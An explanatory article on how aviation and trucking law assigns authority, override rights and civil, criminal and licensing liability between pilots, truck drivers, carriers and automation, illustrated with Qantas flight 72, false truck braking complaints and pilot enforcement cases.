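# Pilots and truck drivers in partly automated vehicles: legal authority, override rights and liability

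## How the work is divided in partly automated aircraft and trucks

Software does much of the flying in airliners and a growing part of the driving in heavy trucks, while a licensed person stays on board and is responsible for the result. In an airliner that person is the pilot in command, whom European rules call the commander. In a truck it is the driver, who usually works for a motor carrier, the company that operates the truck and must obey the federal safety rules. The software usually does roughly what the person would have done, and legal questions arise when it does not.

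On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when its autopilot disconnected and the captain took manual control. About two minutes later the nose dropped abruptly. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, the small lever used to steer an Airbus, but by his account this seemed to have no effect at first. The aircraft then responded, and he climbed back to his assigned altitude after a drop of 650 feet. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) described this sequence in an interim report, *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2009), and explained it in its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011). One of the three units that feed air data to the flight control computers had begun sending false values, and the computers used them and commanded the dive. The first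 command lasted under two seconds. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The truck case is smaller and relies on one driver's account. The driver was accelerating a 2020 Freightliner Cascadia through a slight left curve and could see a vehicle stopped in a paved turnout, outside the travel lane. The truck's collision system gave a warning and braked hard for about half a second. The driver had half expected this after many false warnings over 88,000 miles in that truck. The account appears on a website that republishes such complaints, under the title *NHTSA Complaint #11485792*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that investigates vehicle defects, lists the same number among the 18 complaints that prompted the inquiry it opened in *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2023).

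### In the cockpit

Before departure the crew enters a route into the flight management computer, which works out the aircraft's path over the ground and its climb and descent. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to follow that path or a simpler instruction that a pilot dials in, such as a heading or altitude. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, defines an autopilot in *AC 120-67* as a system for automatic control of pitch and roll and, in some cases, yaw (the swing of the nose left or right). The autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, adjusts engine power to hold the speed or thrust set by the crew or the flight management computer.

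Envelope protection is separate from the autopilot, though people often confuse the two. On an A330, the sidestick has no direct mechanical link to the control surfaces. It sends signals to computers, which move the surfaces. In what Airbus calls normal law, the computers keep the aircraft within limits on pitch, bank, speed, load on the airframe and angle of attack, whatever the pilot does with the stick. The angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the wing, and the wing stalls if it grows too large. After certain failures, the system drops to alternate law, where some protections disappear or work differently, and then to direct law, where there are no protections and the surfaces move in proportion to the stick. Some limits are hard, meaning the pilot cannot exceed them, while others are soft, meaning the pilot can exceed them by applying enough force.

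Software still helps control the aircraft after the pilot switches off the autopilot. On flight 72, the autopilot was already off when the nose dropped, and the captain was flying by hand through computers that had bad angle-of-attack data. The ATSB knew of no other case of this fault in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister type, and Airbus later rewrote the algorithm.

Airline crews do much more than watch the automation. They split the work between a pilot flying, who controls the path of the aircraft, and a pilot monitoring, who checks that path, calls out deviations and steps in if necessary. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), its non-binding advice to airlines, the FAA says that the pilot flying is "always controlling the airplane whether autoflight systems are on or off". On this view the autopilot is one of the pilot's tools, and engaging it does not delegate control.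 Both pilots must know where the aircraft is going and be able to fly it there by hand, at any moment and, if necessary, for the whole flight. The FAA also warns airlines against policies that deal only with the use of automation, because these can shift responsibility for the flight path onto the equipment.

In the same document, the FAA notes that pilots fly by hand for only a small part of total flight time, usually just takeoff and landing, and names the decay of manual skill as a potential weak point. The system therefore relies on the crew to take over from equipment that gives them few chances to practise flying by hand.

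The FAA has since tried to put the division of work into categories. Its starting point, in *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), is that designers automate tasks and not aircraft, so that "autonomous aircraft" is too loose a phrase to regulate with. For each task the FAA looks at whether the automation can do it, whether a pilot must monitor, and whether the pilot can do it instead:

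| FAA category | Can the automation perform the task? | Must the pilot monitor? | Can the pilot perform the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

An airline autopilot monitored by two pilots looks like supervised automation. A hard limit is more difficult to classify. When it prevents a stall, it comes close to the last row for that task alone, because the pilot has no ordinary means of overriding it, but the FAA does not discuss this example.

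The FAA also splits responsibility. The manufacturer must design and build systems that perform their intended function. The pilot must conduct each flight safely with the equipment and conditions at hand. The airline must support the pilot before and during the flight.

### In the truck

Most of the automation in trucks with a driver at the wheel is either automatic emergency braking or continuous driver assistance. Emergency braking uses sensors to monitor the road ahead and applies the brakes when its software detects an imminent collision. Driver assistance keeps the truck in its lane and controls its speed and its distance from the vehicle in front. The industry classifies these features on a scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

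| SAE level | What the system does while engaged | Who must watch the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver |
| 3 | Drives in limited conditions and signals when a human must take over | The system, with a fallback-ready user who must respond to the signal |
| 4 | Drives in limited conditions and needs no human to take over | The system |
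| 5 | Drives in all conditions | The system |

The most important legal distinction is between SAE Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2 and below, the human must watch the road throughout, even when their hands and feet are doing little. At Level 3 and above, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task while engaged. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public handout of the SAE chart, describes the lower levels with the words "You are driving", even with your feet off the pedals. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* says that anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving, but notes that the law may define "driving" more broadly.

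The trade association for self-driving vehicles makes the same distinction. In *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, Farrah (2026) told a Senate committee on the association's behalf that driver assistance is helpful but "is not autonomous driving". The association's members have an interest in not having Level 2 crashes counted against them, but he is right about the definition.

SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) lists automatic emergency braking as an example of Level 0. SAE International's 2018 edition of the *Taxonomy and Definitions* explains that the intervention is momentary, so it does not change the driver's role. Under the scale, the driver is therefore still driving even when the system brakes the truck to a stop.

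The levels describe features, so one truck can operate at Level 2 on the highway and Level 0 in the yard, depending on what the driver has switched on. The levels are also not law. SAE's early summary, *Automated driving*, called them "technical rather than legal". A court or an agency starts from its own statute, which may or may not follow the scale.

The braking complaints show how much can go wrong at Level 0. Some drivers described a brief loss of speed, and others a full stop in the travel lane. According to Trucking Dive, a trade publication, several had the problem as they approached bridges and overhead signs. When NHTSA's test centre drove a Cascadia towards a steel plate of the kind that covers a road trench, the truck braked hard. The maker, Daimler Truck North America, replied that the plate did not represent real-world driving. By October 2025, when the agency upgraded its inquiry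 in a second notice, *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), it had 347 reports from an estimated 250,000 trucks. Of these, 24 involved a crash and 13 an alleged injury. One report mentions a fatality, although the notice's table lists no deaths. Daimler maintains that the vast majority of false activations are very short and slow the truck by about five miles per hour. NHTSA had not found a defect when it published the notice.

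### Ability, right, duty and liability

An override is a human control input that replaces, stops or outweighs what the automation is doing. In April 2026 NHTSA sent Daimler a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), including which driver inputs override the automated braking, how far the driver must press the pedal, and whether the driver must first release the accelerator completely. The letter covers only whether a driver physically can override the automation. Whether the driver is allowed or required to do so, and who pays or is punished afterwards, are separate questions, and arguments about automation go wrong when people confuse them.

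In a hypothetical case, a tractor-trailer's emergency braking reacts to an overhead sign while a car is following close behind.

If a truck's software brakes for a sign that doesn't require stopping, the driver may legally keep going. But if the software ignores the accelerator until the driver releases it and presses again, the driver cannot override the braking in the second or so available. The captain of flight 72 also briefly had the right to override the automation but not the ability when he pulled on the sidestick.

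If a line of stopped cars were under the sign, the same push on the pedal might still cancel the braking, because the pedal works the same way whether or not the obstacle is real. The driver would be able to override the braking but would plainly have no right to.

Go back to the empty road and suppose the driver is looking at a phone. The duty to watch the road and correct the truck's mistake still exists, but a driver who has not noticed the mistake is in no position to correct it. If the car behind stops in time, nobody has a loss to claim for, and so there is a duty, and a breach of it, with no damages to pay. (Duty and right do not come apart so cleanly. A law that requires an override will normally permit it too, and the hard cases are those where two rules, or a rule and an employer, point in opposite directions.)

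Finally, suppose the car does hit the trailer and a court finds the driver negligent. The motor carrier may have to pay under vicarious liability, an employer's duty to pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, even though nobody in its office could have braked or had a duty to brake at that moment.

### The two licences and three kinds of liability

A pilot certificate is the FAA's permission to act as a pilot. The captain of a US airliner needs the highest grade, the airline transport pilot certificate, and a type rating, which is a qualification for one model of large or jet aircraft. States issue commercial driver's licences (CDLs) under federal minimum standards. A CDL's class depends on the vehicle's size and configuration, not its make or software.

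When new automation changes what a pilot needs to know, the FAA can add requirements to the type rating. A truck driver, however, can move from one braking system to another on the same CDL, and the carrier decides whether to provide training on the differences. The two systems may behave quite differently. For example, NHTSA found that one supplier's braking system drew significantly fewer complaints than Daimler's own on the same truck models.

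Perlman, Bogard and colleagues (2018) noted in *Review of the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations for Automated Commercial Vehicles* that federal rules for trucks cover equipment, training, licensing and operation, while those for passenger cars cover only equipment. The drafters of the truck rules assumed that a human was solely responsible for driving. That assumption fits a Level 2 truck reasonably well, but it fits badly once an automated driving system (ADS) is doing the driving. Perlman and colleagues thought that much would then depend on how broadly the word "driver" can be interpreted.

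When something goes wrong, the person on board may face three kinds of liability:

- **Civil liability** is an obligation to pay for harm done to someone else. The injured person brings the claim and usually has to show only that it is more likely than not to be true.
- **Criminal liability** is exposure to punishment by the state, such as a fine or prison. A prosecutor brings the case and must prove it beyond reasonable doubt.
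- **Licensing liability** is the risk of losing the certificate or CDL, for a time or for good. The authority behind the licence can act on a broken rule even if nobody was hurt.

One event can set off all three, and they need not end the same way.

### The order in which to ask

The facts of an incident are easier to judge in a fixed order, because each answer narrows the next.

1. **Which system was engaged?** "The autopilot did it" would have been wrong on flight 72, and "the truck was driving itself" would be wrong of a Cascadia braking for a sign. The answer fixes who had to be watching.
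2. **Who was in charge?** On an airliner this is the pilot in command, even when the other pilot is flying. In a truck at Level 2 or below it is the driver, and at Level 3 or above the answer depends on the law of the place.
3. **Could that person have overridden the system, and should they have?** Ability comes first, measured in the seconds actually available and with the information actually on display. Only then is there much point in asking about right and duty.
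4. **Who pressed them?** A manager may have insisted on the software's route, speed or fuel figure. So may a dispatcher, who in a US airline is a licensed person sharing responsibility for planning and releasing the flight, and in trucking is an unlicensed employee who assigns loads and schedules.
5. **Who answers for the result?** This takes a separate answer for civil, criminal and licensing liability, and the candidates include the operator, the employer and the manufacturer.

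## What authority the law gives a pilot

International, US and European rules each give the pilot in command final authority, which is the legal power to make the last decision about how to operate the aircraft. The rules differ in what this authority covers, and it has limits under all of them.

### The rules on command

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations body, sets common rules of the air in *Annex 2* (2024). The pilot in command is responsible for following these rules "whether manipulating the controls or not" and has "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft". The pilot may depart from the rules only when safety makes this absolutely necessary. Annex 2 applies without exception over the high seas. Elsewhere, if it conflicts with the rules of the country being flown over, that country's rules apply.

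The US counterpart is 14 CFR 91.3, titled *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* in eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. It makes the pilot in command directly responsible for, and the final authority on, the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot in command may break any rule of Part 91, the general operating rules, as far as the emergency requires. The FAA may then ask for a written report.

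The rule gives the pilot both authority and responsibility in the same sentence. The aviation lawyer Greg Reigel (2005) notes in *Pilot In Command* that accident investigators and claimants' lawyers rely on that sentence to hold the pilot responsible after a crash.

Domestic airline flights also come under 14 CFR 121.533, a Federal Aviation Administration rule that makes the airline responsible for operational control, meaning authority over starting, conducting and ending a flight. During flight time, the captain commands the aircraft and crew and is responsible for the safety of everyone on board. The rule also gives the captain full control and authority "without limitation" in the operation of the aircraft, but this phrase refers to authority "over other crewmembers and their duties". A captain can direct a flight engineer without holding a flight engineer's certificate, for example,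 but must still follow the other regulations.

European rules are similar but more detailed. The UK has kept them under the same numbers, and its Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) publishes its own copy. Under CAA's *CAT.GEN.MPA.105 Responsibilities of the commander*, the commander is responsible for the people and cargo from boarding until leaving the aircraft. The commander is also responsible for the operation of the aeroplane from when it is first ready to taxi until it has stopped and its main engines are off, and has authority "to give all commands and take any appropriate actions". Under CAA's *CAT.GEN.MPA.110 Authority of the commander*, the airline must take reasonable measures to make everyone on board obey lawful safety commands.

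The commander is still a member of the crew, with the ordinary duties in the CAA's *CAT.GEN.MPA.100 Crew responsibilities*. These include carrying out the safety duties in the airline's operations manual and not working when unfit or in any doubt about being able to do the job. The airline has its own responsibility for the operation of the aircraft under the European rules compiled in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Easy Access Rules for Air Operations* (2022), so European law makes both the airline and the commander responsible. The airline can also shape the commander's decisions in advance through the manual.

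### What final authority is authority over

These rules give the pilot authority over an aircraft and people. They name crew members, passengers, dispatchers and, in Annex 2, air traffic controllers. None of the rules gives software authority or lists it among those the pilot commands.

These rules mention equipment in two places, both times as something that people use or report on. Under Annex 2, pilots remain responsible for avoiding collisions, including by manoeuvres based on resolution advisories, which are a collision avoidance system's instructions to climb or descend. Other rules separately require pilots to follow those advisories. ICAO defines the system as one that provides advice to the pilot. The European rule on crew duties requires crew members to report faults and malfunctions to the commander.

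The age of the texts may explain this gap, which still has legal effects. ICAO's council adopted Annex 2 in 1948, and the FAA's airline rule dates from 1964, before airliners had flight management computers.

A captain who rejects a route or fuel figure from planning software breaks no command rule, because the software has no authority over the captain. The route or figure gains legal weight only when someone with authority adopts it, for example when a dispatcher puts it in the flight release, the airline requires it in its manual, or a controller clears the aircraft along the route. If the captain then rejects it, the rules governing the captain's relationship with that person or organisation apply.

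Responsibility cannot pass to the autopilot either. The words "whether manipulating the controls or not" were probably written with a second pilot in mind, but they also apply when a machine is flying. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues for the standards body ASTM, concludes that only a human or an organisation of humans can be accountable. US aviation rules define a "person" as an individual, a firm, a government body or a similar entity, which excludes software. The paper's conclusion is more telling because several of its contributors work for companies developing highly automated aircraft. They would keep the airline or other operator accountable for its automation's decisions.

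The same paper separates control authority, which automation can exercise, from command authority, which includes the power to break a rule in an emergency. US law gives that power only to the pilot in command, not even to the airline. Blanks and colleagues cite EASA's position that "a human is always in command". They ask whether a pilot could exercise the emergency power in advance by configuring how the automation will respond. This would be hard to reconcile with 14 CFR 91.3, which permits a departure only "to the extent required to meet that emergency". A pilot can hardly judge that extent before the emergency exists.

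A pilot's final authority also does not make the aircraft respond to the controls, as the captain of Qantas flight 72 found. The command rules do not cover the design of the controls, which is regulated elsewhere in aviation law.

### Where the authority stops

Reigel describes final authority as discretion within the regulations. Outside an emergency, the pilot has the last word only among lawful choices.

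Some limits on a pilot's authority come from the aircraft's design approval. Regulators attach operating limitations to the designs they approve, and the operator has to plan flights within them. European rules make this a personal duty for private pilots. Under CAA's *NCO.GEN.105 Pilot-in-command responsibilities and authority*, these pilots may start a flight only if satisfied that it meets all the operational limitations. A captain cannot use final authority to approve a takeoff above the aircraft's maximum weight.

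Air traffic control also limits the pilot's authority. A pilot can refuse a clearance, which is the controller's authorisation to fly a particular route or altitude, or ask for a different one. Under 14 CFR 91.123, a pilot who has accepted a clearance must follow it unless there is an emergency or the controller amends it.

Section 91.13 of 14 CFR also prohibits operating an aircraft in a careless or reckless manner that endangers other people's lives or property. Annex 2 has a close equivalent. The FAA can charge carelessness as a separate violation based on its own facts, but it more often adds the charge to another violation. If it proves that a pilot broke an operating rule, a finding of carelessness follows automatically.

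The captain shares authority over planning. On domestic airline flights, 14 CFR 121.533 makes the captain and the dispatcher jointly responsible for preflight planning, delay and the dispatch release, the document that authorises the flight. The rule for international airline flights is nearly identical, except that the dispatcher issues "instructions" as well as information. On supplemental flights, which are mostly charter and cargo, the airline's director of operations takes the dispatcher's place, and the two remain jointly responsible during the flight, including for diversions.

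### Pilots who claimed an emergency

When the FAA suspends or revokes a certificate, the pilot can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). In *FAA v. Merrell*, the U.S. Court of Appeals called this a "split-enforcement" system, in which the FAA writes and enforces the rules and the NTSB acts as an impartial judge. A pilot who has broken a rule can argue that an emergency justified breaking it.

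The argument succeeded for Ted Moore, captain of Hawaiian Airlines flight 939 from Anchorage to Honolulu in November 1997. While he was taxiing, controllers moved him to a runway whose departure procedure required a right turn at nine miles or 2,000 feet, whichever came first. He had to complete the turn by ten miles. He said he began it at nine miles, but the first officer, who had misunderstood the procedure, told him not to turn. Moore rolled out, reviewed the procedure with the crew and started the turn again, but too late. An FAA inspector on board put the turn at 11 or 12 miles.

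The NTSB (2001) held that Moore had clearly departed from his clearance. It also held that the confusion in the cockpit was an emergency, because it could jeopardise the flight's safety, and that Moore had not caused it. He did not have to declare the emergency to controllers who were already tracking him. The Board dismissed the case, partly because the FAA's evidence was weak. The FAA had not proved the aircraft's weight or used the weather to argue that he should have foreseen the problem. The Board thought he might have been careless in not telling controllers that he would miss the turn, but the FAA had never clearly charged him with that.

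Leonard Specht, a TWA captain, lost his case in the Eighth Circuit's *Leonard J. Specht v. Civil Aeronautics Bd* (1958), which includes a transcript of his radio calls. He was flying from New York to St Louis in January 1957, and controllers were holding him at 14,000 feet because another airline's aircraft was above him at 16,000. That aircraft had taken off after his and had the altitude he wanted. Specht told the controllers to get it out of the way, declared an emergency and climbed through its altitude to 18,000 feet. The other pilot reported seeing him no more than a mile away.

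Specht later said that ice was building up on his aircraft, and his co-pilot generally supported him. But he had not given the controllers a reason when they asked. The first mention of ice in the radio record came about 15 minutes after he declared the emergency, in a message to his company. A note about ice in his flight log was written between the lines, and the aircraft had climbed faster than expected for one weighed down by ice. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which judged such cases at the time, found him "truculent and in an angry mood" and revoked his airline transport rating, though he could still fly as a co-pilot. The Eighth Circuit held that the evidence could support the board's finding, without deciding for itself whether there had been dangerous ice.

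The two cases differ largely in their evidence. The FAA's inspector contradicted Moore, but Moore's crew confirmed his story, and the judge who heard the witnesses believed it. The judge thought the inspector might have missed conversations or misread instruments. Specht's co-pilot supported him too, but the record of Specht's radio calls undermined his story. A captain's written report can add to the record. 14 CFR 91.3 requires a report only on request, but the NTSB noted that an airline captain had ten days to file one, which the airline then forwarded to the FAA.

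*Legal Briefing*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), explains that a pilot who created an emergency cannot use it as a defence. This exception is not in the text of the rule but developed through decisions. In *Quinn v. Pena*, a federal appeals court applied it to a pilot who did not dispute that she had committed several violations. Shackelford's *NTSB affirms rejection of airman's emergency defense to airspace incursion* describes a helicopter pilot whose emergency defence also failed. He said that weather had disoriented him before he entered controlled airspace without radio contact, and he received a 45-day suspension.

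The same tests should apply to a pilot who overrides software, although none of these pilots did. If an autopilot climbs away from the assigned altitude, a captain who claims an emergency will need to show what failed and that the crew had not entered the wrong altitude. A fuel emergency is harder to defend. If a captain accepts the software's fuel figure despite serious doubts and then runs short, the FAA may be able to say the emergency was of the captain's own making, because the captain shared responsibility for the plan.

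### One flight through the rules

Suppose an airline's planning software routes a domestic flight close to forecast thunderstorms and allots little fuel for a detour. The dispatcher accepts the plan, but the captain thinks the flight needs another 1,500 pounds of fuel.

Before departure, the captain can refuse to accept the dispatch release. The captain and dispatcher are jointly responsible for the release, so the dispatcher cannot properly send the flight on the software's fuel figure alone. The captain should say that the flight would be unsafe as planned, not just that more fuel would be welcome, because 14 CFR 121.533 makes the dispatcher responsible for cancelling or redispatching a flight if either of them believes it cannot operate safely as planned. The captain's opinion is enough even if the dispatcher still trusts the software.

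The dispatcher can also stop a flight that the captain wants to make, and the airline can cancel it through its operational control. If a captain refuses to fly, the airline might look for another captain, which 14 CFR 121.533 does not forbid. The law on retaliation governs whether the airline may punish the captain who refused.

The captain is in command in the air, but the dispatcher's opinion still counts. Under 14 CFR 121.627, the captain may not continue towards the planned airport if either of them believes the flight cannot be completed safely, unless the captain believes there is no safer procedure. In that case, the rule treats the flight as an emergency.

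| Stage | Only the captain thinks the plan unsafe | Only the dispatcher thinks the plan unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Before departure | The dispatcher must cancel or redispatch | The dispatcher must cancel or redispatch |
| In flight | The captain must stop heading for that airport, unless the captain sees no safer procedure | The captain must stop heading for that airport, unless the captain sees no safer procedure |

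Either person can therefore object to the plan at either stage, but once the aircraft is flying, only the captain can decide that continuing is the safest choice left. The software has no authority over that decision, although it may well have shaped the captain's opinion.

A dispute over Delta flight 1966, from Washington to New York in November 2004, arose when two computers gave different answers about whether the aircraft had enough fuel. During a delay on the ground, controllers offered the crew a route 97 nautical miles longer than planned. The captain entered it into the aircraft's flight management computer, which showed enough fuel. The crew told the dispatcher about the change and took off a minute later. The dispatcher's planning computer then showed too little fuel, and he sent a message telling the crew to refuse the route, but they were already in the air.

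After the crew obtained shortcuts and a higher cruising altitude, the dispatcher calculated that they could continue. Near New York, they declared a fuel emergency when controllers tried to move them back in the landing queue. The FAA suspended the captain for 120 days and the first officer for 45. An administrative law judge reduced the suspensions to 60 and 10 days, and the NTSB (2008) cleared both pilots on appeal.

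The case depended on what the fuel rule required at takeoff. Under 14 CFR 121.639, a domestic flight needs enough fuel to reach its destination, then an alternate airport if one is required, and then to fly for another 45 minutes. No alternate was required that day. According to figures in the NTSB decision, the longer route needed about 4,820 pounds and the reserve another 4,000, or 8,820 in all. The aircraft had 10,500 pounds. It was 520 pounds short only if the requirement also included the full 2,200 pounds of "planned contingency fuel" that Delta's dispatcher had allowed for delays and detours.

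A related rule, 14 CFR 121.647, requires "each person computing fuel" to consider weather, traffic delays and a possible missed approach. The FAA argued that this made all of Delta's contingency fuel compulsory. The Board disagreed, because the FAA had not shown how much extra fuel the rule required or that the aircraft lacked it. The Board did not endorse the crew's judgement, and noted that they had begun asking for shortcuts seven minutes after takeoff.

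The Board treated neither computer's result as the legal standard. A captain who disputes a fuel figure needs to know how much of it is the legal minimum and how much is the airline's own added margin. Neither the captain nor the dispatcher has authority to send a flight with less than the legal minimum. They have to agree on what is safe for any amount above that. The captain of flight 1966 took off before he received the dispatcher's answer. He testified that he would have stayed on the ground to resolve the discrepancy if the message had reached him in time.

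## What authority the law gives a truck driver

The federal trucking rules have no counterpart to the final authority that 14 CFR 91.3 gives a pilot. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses in interstate commerce, imposes many duties and prohibitions on drivers, and a driver's authority follows from these. If the law forbids a driver to continue, the driver can refuse, and the motor carrier cannot lawfully overrule that decision.

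### Duties that work as authority

The bad-weather rule gives a truck driver the authority closest to a captain's. Under eCFR's *§ 392.14 Hazardous conditions; extreme caution*, a driver must use extreme caution and slow down when snow, ice, fog, rain, dust, smoke or a similar hazard reduces visibility or traction. If conditions become dangerous enough, the truck must stop until it is safe to go on. The rule does not specify who judges the danger. FMCSA's guidance, *§392.14 Hazardous conditions; extreme caution* (2020), makes the driver "clearly responsible" for that decision. Guidance is only the agency's reading of its rule, but a carrier that overruled a driver on an icy road would be contradicting its regulator's interpretation.

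Under 49 CFR 392.3, in eCFR's *Subpart A—General*, a driver may not drive when illness, fatigue or anything else has made it unsafe or is likely to, and the carrier may not "require or permit" it. The driver will usually be the first to know that driving is unsafe for these reasons, so a carrier that ignores a driver's report of exhaustion takes a serious legal risk, although the rule does not make the report conclusive.

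The driver also has some authority over whether the truck goes out. Under 49 CFR 396.13, part of eCFR's *Part 396—Inspection, Repair, and Maintenance*, a driver must be satisfied before setting off that the truck is in safe operating condition, and must review and sign the last defect report if there is one. The previous driver must list in that report, at the end of the day, any defect that would affect safety. Before the truck goes out again, the carrier must certify either that it has repaired the defect or that no repair is necessary. FMCSA states in *Section § 396.13* (2020) that a driver must refuse a truck that lacks this certificate, and that both driver and carrier face penalties if the truck moves.

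These inspection rules matter for automation because they cover faults that the weather rule does not. For example, a Freightliner Cascadia that brakes hard for overhead signs has no problem with visibility or traction. A driver who has had several of these false activations in one week could reasonably list them in the daily report, and the carrier would have to act on the report. The carrier might well certify that no repair is necessary, especially if the dealer finds nothing wrong, but the next driver must still be satisfied that the truck is safe.

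A separate rule, 49 CFR 396.7, forbids anyone to operate a truck in a condition likely to cause an accident or breakdown. The driver would have to rely on this general wording, because the list of parts that a driver must check under 49 CFR 392.7 dates from 1968 and covers brakes, steering, tyres, horn and mirrors, but not cameras, radar or software. The complaints to NHTSA cover only a small share of the trucks, so a driver could hardly refuse every Cascadia because of them. Repeated false braking by one truck is much better evidence that the rule applies to that truck.

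FindLaw's *§ 49.390.11 Motor carrier to require observance of driver regulations* reproduces a rule that the carrier must make its drivers observe every duty and prohibition the safety rules impose on them. The definitions in eCFR's *Part 390—Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations; General* count employees who dispatch drivers as part of the "motor carrier". A dispatcher who tells a driver to keep going across ice therefore pushes the driver towards a breach and also puts the carrier in breach of its own duty.

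| Rule (49 CFR) | What the driver must do | What the carrier must do | When the truck may go on anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 392.14, hazardous conditions | Slow down, and stop if it is dangerous enough | Make the driver comply | To the nearest safe point, if stopping would put passengers in more danger |
| 392.3, illness and fatigue | Not drive when unfit or likely to become unfit | Not require or permit it | To the nearest place that removes the hazard, in a grave emergency |
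| 396.13, inspection | Be satisfied that the truck is safe, and review and sign the last defect report | Repair defects or certify that no repair is necessary | No exception |
| 396.7, unsafe condition | Not operate a truck likely to crash or break down | The same | To the nearest place for repairs, if that is safer than staying on the road |

### Where the driver has less authority than a pilot

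These rules give a truck driver a few narrow exceptions rather than a pilot's broad emergency power. Those in the last column of the table only allow the truck to reach the nearest suitable place. Otherwise, 49 CFR 392.2 requires the driver to obey the traffic laws of wherever the truck is. A driver who crosses a solid line to avoid a collision would need an excuse under state law.

A truck driver also has less say over lawful choices than an airline captain, who shares in planning the route. Suppose routing software sends a truck over a mountain pass in January. If the pass is icy, the driver can stop under 392.14 without anyone's agreement. If the driver is too tired for the climb, 392.3 applies. But if the road is dry and the driver is rested and thinks the valley route is better, none of these rules applies, and the carrier can insist on the pass.

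Under 49 CFR 392.6, a carrier may not schedule a run that would require the driver to speed. This should apply even if software calculated the schedule. But the carrier may impose safety requirements stricter than the federal ones. A company rule that drivers must keep lane-keeping or emergency braking switched on would probably count as one, at least where the equipment works properly.

These duties would not help a driver much without federal law on coercion and retaliation, which restricts a carrier's ability to fire drivers who rely on them. That law has its own conditions.

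### Who counts as the driver

All of these rules apply to a "driver", which Part 390 defines as "any person who operates any commercial motor vehicle". The definition of "operator" refers back to "driver", and "operate" is not defined, so it has its ordinary meaning. A "person" can be an individual, a company or another organised group, but not software.

The law is easy to apply at Level 2 because the human who supervises the system is plainly operating the truck. The driver must still stop for ice and refuse to drive when exhausted. Level 2 automation does raise questions about equipment. Perlman and colleagues noted that federal rules restrict added equipment that makes a truck less safe, and that these rules could affect even ordinary driver assistance. They thought FMCSA could resolve many such problems by interpreting its existing rules.

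The answer is less clear at Level 3, but the better reading is that the fallback-ready user remains the driver throughout. The fatigue rule covers a driver who is likely to become unfit as well as one who already is, so it would make little sense for it to exclude someone who may have to steer an 80,000-pound truck at a few seconds' notice. A carrier could argue that the fallback-ready user is not operating the truck until they take over from the ADS, but it would be unwise to rely on that argument.

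On that reading, the weather rule would make the fallback-ready user responsible for deciding when the road has become too dangerous, even though the system's design allows them to stop watching it. A system that detects ice and prompts the user to take over in time would avoid the problem. If the system keeps driving instead, the user may have broken a duty they had no reason to think about.

At Level 4 there may be nobody on board, so the definition of "driver" has to be read much more broadly. Because a company can be a "person", the carrier itself might be the driver. The rule on the carrier's duty says that a carrier who is a driver "shall likewise be bound", although this was probably written with self-employed truckers in mind. A company can meet some of a driver's duties, such as checking the tyres, by sending a mechanic. But rules against driving while ill or drunk cannot sensibly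 apply to a company, and 392.3 refers to the driver as "him/her".

Perlman and colleagues considered three other candidates for the role of driver: the automated driving system (ADS), a technician who rides along without driving, and a supervisor watching from a remote office. Each fits some rules and not others; limits on working hours, for example, suit a remote supervisor reasonably well but make no sense for software. They also separated the question of whether a truck's driver must hold a licence from whether a truck must have a human driver at all. The first question has a clear answer, but the second is less obvious because the people who wrote the rules took the answer for granted. The Vienna Convention, the road treaty that much of Europe follows, instead starts from the principle that every moving vehicle has a driver.

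Police in San Bruno, California, pulled over an autonomous vehicle that had made an illegal U-turn during a drink-driving operation. According to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*, they could not issue a citation under state law because there was no human driver.

### The person in Aurora's driver's seat

In 2025 Aurora Innovation, which develops self-driving trucks, put humans back in the driver's seat of what Land Line's *Self-driving trucks roll back into statehouse fights* calls its "so-called driverless trucks". Someone in the cab is not automatically a driver, because the federal definitions depend on who operates the truck, not on where people sit. The definitions have no entry for an observer.

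An observer's authority would therefore depend on the job the company gave them. Someone there only to watch and take notes is not operating the truck. If that person saw ice ahead, 392.14 would not make them responsible for stopping or let them overrule the company. But if Aurora expected them to brake or take the wheel when the system made a mistake, they would look very much like a driver, whatever their title. They would then need a CDL and would have to follow the rules on fatigue and hours.

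An observer who reports faults could count as an employee without being a driver. Part 390 defines an "employee" as anyone whose work for the employer directly affects the safety of a commercial vehicle, including mechanics and freight handlers. An observer who met this definition would have to follow whatever rules apply to employees, but would not have a driver's power to stop the truck. Anyone who accepts such a post should ask for a written answer on whether they may, or must, take over when the truck does something dangerous.

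### States that require a person and states that do not

States license drivers and write traffic laws, so they can decide who or what counts as a driver for those purposes. Their decisions do not change the federal definition of a driver in interstate commerce. A state's traffic code could treat the automated driving system (ADS) as a truck's driver while federal law still left the question open.

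Some legislators want to treat the ADS as the driver. Jacob Hummel, president of the Missouri AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, told a House committee that two 2026 bills would do this, according to Land Line. He objected that the bills would remove the need for a licensed human and weaken worker protections that depend on being the driver. The second objection has some force even for people who stay on board, because the duty to stop for ice also entitles a driver to stop, and a person who is no longer the driver may lose both the duty and the right. One of the bills, HB2069, passed the House, but the session ended without a final Senate vote, according to Land Line's *States move to slam brakes on self-driving trucks*.

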